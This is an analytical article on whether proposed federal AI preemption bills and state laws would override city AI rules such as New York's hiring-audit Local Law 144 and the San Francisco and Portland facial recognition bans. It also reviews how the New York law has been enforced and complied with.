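# Should federal AI preemption override city rules such as New York's hiring-audit law?

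## City AI rules and what federal preemption would do to them

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state or local law, or when state law overrides local law. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have proposed several measures that would preempt rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The public debate has mostly been about state rules, but cities have AI rules too. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants, San Francisco bars its police from using facial recognition, and Portland, Oregon, bars shops and restaurants from using it on their customers. A federal clause that Congress writes with state legislatures in mind may also end these city rules, and whether it does can depend on a few words in a definition.

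A moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states and their "political subdivisions" from enforcing AI rules for ten years. The term is the usual statutory one for cities, counties and other local governments that a state has created. Congress removed the moratorium from that summer's budget law before passing it. New York's hiring law was among the rules at stake. *'Big Beautiful Bill' Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities … For Now* (2025), by the law firm Proskauer, listed it beside statutes in Colorado and Illinois as one of the prominent employment rules that cities and states remained free to enforce. Later bills vary in what they would displace, so it is still an open question whether the federal proposals reach city rules and whether they should.

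### Three kinds of preemption, two governments above a city

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law, and courts treat city ordinances like state statutes for this purpose. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that names the laws it displaces, and lawsuits are then mostly about what the clause covers. Conflict preemption requires no such clause. It displaces a local rule if nobody could obey both the rule and the federal law, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Field preemption displaces even local rules that are consistent with federal law, if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for other regulators. The Supreme Court applied field preemption in 1973 to strike down a Burbank, California, ordinance that barred jets from taking off at night. It held that federal agencies had full control of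 aircraft noise, although no federal statute expressly forbade such a curfew.

The dispute over AI preemption is almost entirely about express preemption. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) points out that cities and states are acting without any broad national AI statute, so a city rule has little federal AI law to conflict with and no field that Congress has already filled. The moratorium was a sweeping express preemption clause. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that it would have displaced local rules whether or not they conflicted with a federal standard, and that it put no federal oversight in their place. It would have barred enforcement of those rules for ten years without repealing them, so job applicants could not have relied on them during that time.

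State legislatures can also override city AI rules. The federal Constitution does not mention cities. They get their powers from state constitutions and statutes, and a state legislature can usually take back the powers it has granted. Many states, for instance, bar their cities from setting a local minimum wage. New York's legislature could likewise override the city's hiring law on its own. A federal bill that spares state AI laws therefore does not by itself protect a city's rules from its state legislature.

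### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The Public Advocate describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The statute is about three pages long, and most of the detail is in rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion.

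The law's scope depends heavily on the phrase "substantially assists or replaces". Under the 2023 rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight. The rules also require that a computer choose, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance, so the law does not cover an employer that ranks applicants with a points formula a manager wrote by hand. The law also excludes software that only transcribes video interviews.

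According to DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. Employment agencies in the city must also comply. The law applies to screening at any stage, not just the final choice. But the person must have applied for a specific position, so an employer may use software without an audit to search a résumé bank or decide whom to invite to apply. The employer or agency is responsible for complying, not the vendor that built the tool.

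Before using a covered tool, the employer must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor may arrange one audit for many customers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the shared audit only if it gave the auditor its own data. The data must come from real use of the tool. If there are too few for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data and explain why. Nobody may guess an applicant's missing race or sex from other information. The calculation leaves out people whose category is unknown, and the employer publishes how many there were.

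The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects applicants from different groups. The auditor computes each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, and the impact ratio for women is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Federal guidelines on employee selection have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in this example would have had to pass 32 women to reach 0.8.

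The auditor must repeat the calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, and the combined figures can differ considerably from the others. In one of the city's examples, a résumé screener has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Women's ratio against men is 0.979, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its ratio if the summary gives the reason and the group's raw figures. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, women's ratio is 0.82 and Asian women's is 0.33.

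The employment section of the employer's website must then show, or link to, the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the date the employer began using the tool. This information must stay up for at least six months after the tool is last used.

The employer's duty also ends with publication. The law sets no passing score, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.625, or even 0.33, may keep using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law does not require any specific action on the results. Because it is a disclosure law, its effect depends on people reading the disclosures. Employers are still subject to ordinary discrimination law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure falls more heavily on one group (a "disparate impact"), the employer must prove that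 the procedure is job-related and a business necessity. Local Law 144 does not affect such claims, and DCWP refers any it receives to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool on them, that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general statement on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or a disability accommodation, though the rules do not require the employer to offer a different process. Within 30 days of a written request, the employer must disclose what kind of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

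The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for thirty days could cost up to $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so a large employer could owe far more for missing notices than for a missing audit. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, and DCWP began enforcing it on July 5 of that year. State auditors later criticised the results of that enforcement.

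### Federal changes that need no preemption

Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which companies with 100 or more employees report the make-up of their workforce each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing that requirement, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The city law defines its audit by the categories that employers must report under the federal regulation. If employers no longer had to report them, a lawyer could argue that the audit has no compulsory categories left. The federal change would therefore put the city law in doubt without preempting it, though the city council could fix this with a short amendment that lists the categories in the city's own code.

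The 0.8 rule of thumb faces a more immediate threat. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Justice Department declared unlawful in a June 9, 2026 opinion, on the ground that they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). These moves have a limited effect on the city law, because the 0.8 figure is not part of Local Law 144 and Title VII's rule on disparate impact is in the statute, where the EEOC cannot rescind it. An opponent might still use the Justice Department's reasoning to argue that publishing ratios by race pushes employers towards race-conscious hiring. The obvious reply is that the law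 does not require employers to change their hiring, whatever the ratios are.

### Surveillance ordinances, and whom a rule binds

The other large group of city AI rules concerns surveillance. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, the best-known outright ban, prohibits city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, but it does not apply to private companies or residents. Oakland's 2018 ordinance instead requires city departments to get approval before acquiring or using a surveillance technology. The department must write an impact report and a proposed use policy, submit them to a citizens' privacy commission, and win a city council vote. An ordinance of this type bans nothing in advance, but it lets the council refuse a particular tool or attach conditions to it.

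Portland went further than either. Chapter 34.10 of its city code, adopted in 2020, bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops, hotels and restaurants. Hung notes exceptions for complying with other laws, unlocking personal devices and some online uses. The ban prevents a grocery chain in Portland from matching shoppers' faces against a list of suspected shoplifters, which it may do in many other American cities.

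San Francisco's ban and Oakland's procedure are own-use rules, which a government makes for its own agencies. Portland's chapter 34.10 and Local Law 144 bind private businesses. A federal clause against "regulating" AI systems could, read literally, cover all four, but the case for preempting own-use rules is very different from the case for preempting rules on businesses. The usual complaint is that a company cannot serve a national market under hundreds of local rulebooks. An own-use rule doesn't give the company another rulebook to follow, though the company loses the government as a customer.

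Preemption would also have less effect on rules governing a city's own use of AI. If Congress stopped San Francisco from enforcing its facial recognition ban, the city could still decline to buy the software, or the mayor could tell the police chief not to use it. New York has no similar fallback, because employers could skip the audit if the city couldn't enforce Local Law 144. The Constitution's anti-commandeering principle also bars Congress from ordering state governments to carry out federal policy. A clause that dictated what a city may forbid its own police to do would come much closer to such an order than one that freed employers from an audit. When Portland banned private use of facial recognition, it also barred its own bureaus from using it. A preemption law limited to rules on business would end the private ban but leave the ban on city bureaus in place.

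Cities are adding more rules on business. San Francisco, Philadelphia and several other cities ban landlords from setting rents with algorithms that pool competitors' private data, and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's council has voted to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods. These ordinances, like the others above, govern how people use AI models, not how companies build or train them, so a federal bill that preempted only rules on model development would seem to leave them all in place.

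## What the bills and the court decisions say about cities

### The 2025 moratorium

The broadest federal proposal applied to both building AI models and using them. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of that year's budget bill. It would have barred any "State or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

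The bill's definition of an automated decision system covered the same techniques and outputs as New York's audit law, Local Law 144, wherever the output served to "materially influence or replace" human decisions. The city's lawyers would have had very little basis for arguing that the law fell outside the moratorium.

The exceptions in the House bill would not have protected city rules like Local Law 144. States and cities could still have enforced laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI, and general laws that treated AI like any other product doing the same job. New York could have kept pursuing employers for discrimination by a recruiter or a program, but Local Law 144 would not have qualified as a general law because it applies only to software. The House also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, but Local Law 144 carries civil fines. This exemption gave the city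 council a reason to make skipping an audit a crime, because the audit requirement might then have survived.

Read literally, the clause also covered San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by its own police. It is less clear whether it covered Portland's ban on private use, because the clause only barred states and their subdivisions from enforcing such rules, and Portland's ban lets people sue businesses that have scanned their faces. A judge might have treated a state court's award of damages as enforcement by the state.

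Senate budget rules required a closer link to federal spending, so the Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, turned the flat ban into a condition on broadband money. A later version centred on a new $500 million fund. Like the ban, the condition covered political subdivisions and their laws, so a state could apparently have lost funds because of a city's rule. Even if New York State had no AI rules of its own, for example, it could have risked its share because New York City fined an employer in Brooklyn. A state that wanted to protect its funding would therefore have had good reason to override its cities' rules first. The text left it unclear whether a city that received none of the money had to comply.

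The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium, which a failed compromise had already shortened to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat to the drafters' need to fit the proposal into a budget bill, not to near-unanimous dislike of preemption, and notes that Cruz pledged to bring it back.

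### The executive order and the White House recommendations

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue over state AI laws. He directed the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous of these laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also asked two federal commissions to consider standards that might preempt state law. The order's operative sections are about "State AI laws" and do not single out local ones.

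An executive order cannot preempt a city rule by itself, because the Supremacy Clause covers federal laws and an order is not one. Agencies can preempt through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. The task force can sue only under an existing federal law or constitutional doctrine, and the Justice Department could have sued a city on those grounds without an order.

The order also called for proposals to Congress, and the White House (2026) published them on March 20 as a national policy framework. The framework urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to spare general laws, zoning decisions about AI infrastructure, and requirements on "a state's own use of AI", including in law enforcement. It does not mention cities or local governments. If "state" includes cities, the last exception would cover San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition.

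City rules on business are at greater risk of preemption. Under the framework, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". A recruiter may read résumés without commissioning an audit, and a shop guard may watch for a known shoplifter, but Local Law 144 and Portland's ban restrict software that does the same things. Whether they survive would depend on what counts as an undue burden. Portland could invoke the exemption for consumer protection, but the framework lists consumer laws as examples of laws of general applicability, and a ban on one technology is hard to describe that way.

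### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft with a much narrower clause. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar any "State or political subdivision thereof" from keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the thresholds for release. Deployment means making the model available to use, copy or combine with other software.

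Section 121 mentions political subdivisions in its ban but only states in its exemptions. It preserves "any State law or regulation" that is generally applicable or that governs activities upon or after deployment, including the use of AI products. A vendor's lawyer could argue that Congress meant to leave local rules on use unprotected. That argument looks weak, because a rule needs an exemption only if the ban covers it, and a rule about use does not regulate development. The argument also conflicts with the drafters' intentions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as preempting "any state or local law" aimed at model development and sparing laws on use or deployment, and it does not suggest that only state laws are spared. Adding "or political subdivision" to the exemptions would remove the doubt.

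### Does a bias audit regulate development?

Critics of the draft argue that its distinction between development and deployment won't work in practice. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argues that only developers have the training data and the records of how they built a model. Without those, a victim often cannot prove discrimination, and nobody but the developer can repair the model. ARI concludes that state rules on hiring algorithms "inevitably reach the development layer", where section 121 would preempt them. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious but sees the same difficulty with laws that require risk assessments or documentation before the release of systems that employers will later use.

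Much depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects them to consider a law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses because in practice it controlled how they operated. By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks section 121 would probably preempt any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. He considers it nearly certain that Colorado's replacement AI law, SB 189, would be preempted.

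Local Law 144 seems to pass this test. The selection rates come from the applicant records of the employer or the vendor's other customers, and the auditor needs neither the training data nor the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The law sets no passing score, so an employer can comply without anyone changing the model. ARI's claim that only developers hold the evidence is too strong here, since plaintiffs were using selection rates to prove disparate impact decades before anyone sold AI hiring tools. ARI's argument is stronger when it comes to fixing a tool. An employer can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.33 what caused the disparity, and will usually need the vendor's help to do more than change the cut-off or drop the tool.

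Tools that employers build themselves are a harder case. Under section 121, whoever fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. Suppose a New York bank fine-tunes a model on its past hires. Local Law 144 requires an audit before the bank screens anyone with it, and because the tool has no record of real use, the auditor would have to use test data. The bank could argue that the city is regulating its evaluation of a model before deployment. The city would answer that the bank may train any model it wants and needs an audit only if it uses the tool on applicants. The city has the better argument, but it isn't certain to win.

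Section 121 would probably let the city keep its current law but block some ways of strengthening it. If the council required vendors to disclose training data or retrain models that scored badly, it would be regulating development under Bullock's test. It is less clear whether requiring a minimum impact ratio would count too, because an employer could comply by no longer using the tool.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

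Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 and still pending in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its preemption clause also applies to political subdivisions, but it is narrower still. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would bar new obligations for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would preserve rules on use and deployment, as well as state procurement rules. New York's audits don't concern catastrophic risk, so the bill would not preempt them.

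Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it would override all state AI laws or only those on advanced models, or whether it would also override city rules.

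In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy moved in the opposite direction in the House, outlining a SAFE AI Act with federal safety requirements for frontier models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy also spoke of room for "Utah and other states". Neither mentioned cities, and the sponsors were still taking advice on the legislative text.

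Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress convenes, with Democrats in control of both houses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce even the FRONTIER Act, and they could then change its preemption clause.

### How courts read silence about cities

Several of these proposals refer only to states, so a city's position may depend on whether judges treat it as part of its state. The Supreme Court did so in *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991). A Wisconsin town had refused to let a landowner spray pesticide from the air. He argued that the federal pesticide statute, which allows "a State" to regulate pesticide use, left towns without that power. All nine justices ruled for the town. The majority reasoned that towns are parts of the states, and that Congress's silence left each state free to share its authority with them.

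*City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002) is the closest precedent for section 121. A federal trucking statute barred any "State" or "political subdivision of a State" from regulating the prices, routes and services of motor carriers, then exempted the safety authority of "a State". Tow-truck operators argued that Congress had deliberately left cities out of the exemption. The Court ruled 7–2 that a state could delegate its safety authority to its cities. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that because Congress had named states and their subdivisions separately in the ban, it must have meant only states in the exemption. A vendor challenging Local Law 144 would have to rely on Scalia's reading, but lower courts must follow the majority's.

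Treating a city as part of its state can also hurt the city. If Congress preempted "state AI laws" without mentioning cities, a company could argue that Local Law 144 counts as one, since New York City's powers come from the state. The city could reply that both decisions resolved doubts in favour of local authority, and that Congress writes "political subdivision" when it means to include cities. Neither case decided whether preempting state laws, without mentioning cities, also preempts city laws.

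The Supreme Court has been reluctant to let federal law interfere between a state and its cities. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), Missouri had barred its cities from selling telecommunications services, and the cities relied on a federal statute that forbade states to prohibit "any entity" from providing them. The Court ruled 8–1 for Missouri because Congress had not said plainly enough that "any entity" included a state's own subdivisions. Justice Souter also observed that when a government regulates itself, the regulator and the regulated are not clearly distinct. Removing the rule doesn't give the government the will or the money to act. The same is true when a city bars its own police from scanning faces.

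*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) raises a more basic obstacle to preempting a ban like San Francisco's. The Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. It held that the anti-commandeering principle stops Congress from ordering a state legislature not to pass a law, as well as from ordering it to pass one. A federal provision counts as preemption only if it is "best read" as regulating private actors. A clause that freed New York employers from the audit would meet that requirement, because it would give private companies a right to use their tools. Lifting San Francisco's ban, however, would not give any company a right to make a sale. The Court had already applied the anti-commandeering principle to local officers in a 1997 case about county sheriffs. Congress could still try to influence police by attaching conditions to federal grants, but cities may refuse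 the grants.

The table shows what each proposal would probably do to the three city rules. The entries for the negotiated bills can be based only on published descriptions. "Doubtful" means a court could reasonably rule either way.

| Proposal | Refers to local governments? | Local Law 144 | San Francisco's police ban | Portland's ban on private use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House text (2025) | Yes | Unenforceable | Covered, but doubtful after *Murphy* | City enforcement barred; private suits doubtful |
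| Executive order (2025) | Not singled out | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| White House recommendations (2026) | No | Doubtful | Probably spared | Doubtful |
| Great American AI Act, section 121 | Yes | Survives; doubtful for tools built in-house | Survives | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
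| SAFE AI Act outline | Not in the announcement | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |

These predictions are based on the bills' wording and on precedent, and a judge deciding a real dispute under a final statute might rule differently. Whether a rule would survive is also a separate question from whether it is worth keeping.

### States that override their own cities

Some states already override their cities' AI rules, which Congress has only proposed to do. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, overrides any local ordinance or rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems", so Houston cannot copy New York's audit law. Texas courts may also have to decide whether the statute overrides a city's limits on its own police department's use of AI.

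California's override is much narrower. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, displaces only local rules that were adopted since the start of that year and specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not affect San Francisco's 2019 ban, which is older and covers a different subject.

After *Nixon*, a federal law that merely left AI use to the states would be unlikely to restore Houston's power to regulate it. Section 121 would therefore change very little for Texas cities, because the state has already taken away the authority over AI use that the draft would leave in place.

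## How the city rules have worked in practice

### The comptroller's audit

New York City barely enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

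DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In those two years it received two about automated hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Complaining was hard, since 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that on one call, the person who answered told the auditor to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Fixing the phone line would probably not have brought in many more complaints, because applicants often don't know that software screened them, and those who do know can't see how much weight the employer gave its score.

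DCWP reviewed 32 companies whose published bias audits had been collected by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

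No judge has ruled on any of the 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several. The bigger limitation is that all 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. That would be a more serious violation than a flawed report.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, to looking for violators without a complaint, or to investigating all the potential violations that the state had found. These refusals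 matter more than the promises, because a department that waits for complaints will seldom hear of an employer that has disclosed nothing. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure compliance with New York's law. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about automated hiring tools. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

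The roughly 95% of employers for which no audit was found were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but give the score no more weight than an interview, in which case the law doesn't apply. Some may have hidden the report so well that nobody found it in half an hour, and others may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing how each employer's recruiters make decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply visibly but can't calculate how many violate the law. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a Spanish job agency, describes the 391 as "covered employers", although nobody has established that the law applies to all of them.

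Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Two firms using the same product could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed an audit.

The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The fieldwork took place within four months of the start of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

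A larger search a year later did not find many more audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools.

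### What the published audits contain

Even the audits that employers publish don't necessarily tell applicants much. Wright and colleagues found that 377 of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were at or above 0.8, the traditional warning line for discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may be keeping them private. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, without explaining why. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

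Those clients may have been acting rationally. The researchers calculated that failing to post an audit could cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 would help a plaintiff's lawyer build a case. Local Law 144 therefore penalises employers to some extent for disclosing poor results, and its fines do little to offset this if the city never imposes them.

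Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, found worse results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Some of these groups are so small that one or two decisions can move the ratio across 0.8.

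Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation, as the rules require. Gerchick and colleagues showed that if a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate would be lowest if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belonged to the group and the tool selected them.

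Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. An audit could therefore report a reassuring ratio even if the tool discriminated substantially against women or men.

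In the worst case, where all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants were spread across groups like the other applicants. A published ratio above 0.8 is therefore often weak evidence that a tool is fair, though neither percentage shows that any tool discriminates.

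Some audits had more basic faults. One used a random-number generator to produce applicants' scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides by the highest rate. The legally required date when the employer began using the tool was missing from 86%. Several reports posted by different employers contained identical results, all in audits by DCI. The employers had probably pooled their data, as the rules allow, but an applicant reading one of these reports can't tell how the tool works at that company.

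Pooling results across hiring stages and salary levels can hide disparities even when the data are complete. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the paper found five disparities at individual stages and salary levels, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. It argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have missed all five. This is slightly overstated, because the New York rules cover screening as well as final hiring, but an audit that combined jobs at every salary could easily have missed the mid-salary result.

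### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most liked the idea of the law but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed the drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition of a covered tool. Civil-society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves, while industry groups had asked the city to keep it.

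The auditors' main difficulty was getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. One auditor reported having to be "aggressive" with a vendor. Some auditors inferred race or sex from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. The auditor who described being "aggressive" also said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could pick the rows that gave "stellar results".

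The auditors also disagreed about what an independent auditor was. Some both audited a tool and advised the client on fixing it, which others considered a conflict of interest. A few employers had another department of the same company do the audit. Several interviewees said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and take bias more seriously. The interviewees sell such services, and the large consulting firms did not take part, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

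### Enforcement since the audit

The city has become more willing to enforce its laws in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, to lead DCWP and gave the agency more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. When the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI in October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described his strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws.

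There is still no publicly known fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144. DCWP's large recoveries have come under other laws. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the department's new data division helped win $131.5 million for DoorDash delivery workers. Walgreens and three other companies agreed to pay more than $2.3 million over scheduling and paid-leave violations. These cases show that the department can take on large employers, but not that it can handle a bias audit, which requires finding out how an employer's recruiters use a score.

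New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, but the council has not fixed the hiring-audit law itself. According to Hoodline, a bill introduced in the spring would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The office would help with the misrouted calls but would not clarify which employers the hiring-audit law covers.

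Mamdani's proposed POWER Act would let New Yorkers sue companies over unfair business practices. Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to sue over a missing audit, so a version of the act that covered hiring could reduce their dependence on DCWP. A second proposal, the UNCAP Act, would let DCWP challenge unconscionable practices more quickly, but it builds on a consumer law that covers the sale of goods and services, not job applications.

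### Hiring outcomes and compliance costs

No study has measured whether Local Law 144 changed who gets hired. Researchers would need hiring records from before and after July 2023, and comparable employers outside the city to separate the law's effect from changes in the job market. The published audits can't substitute for these records because they begin only when the law took effect, they come from the few employers that chose to publish, and many don't identify the version of the tool. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could know whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination. One firm stopped using its tools in New York, which is one of the few documented changes in behaviour, but it is unclear whether its applicants did better with human screeners.

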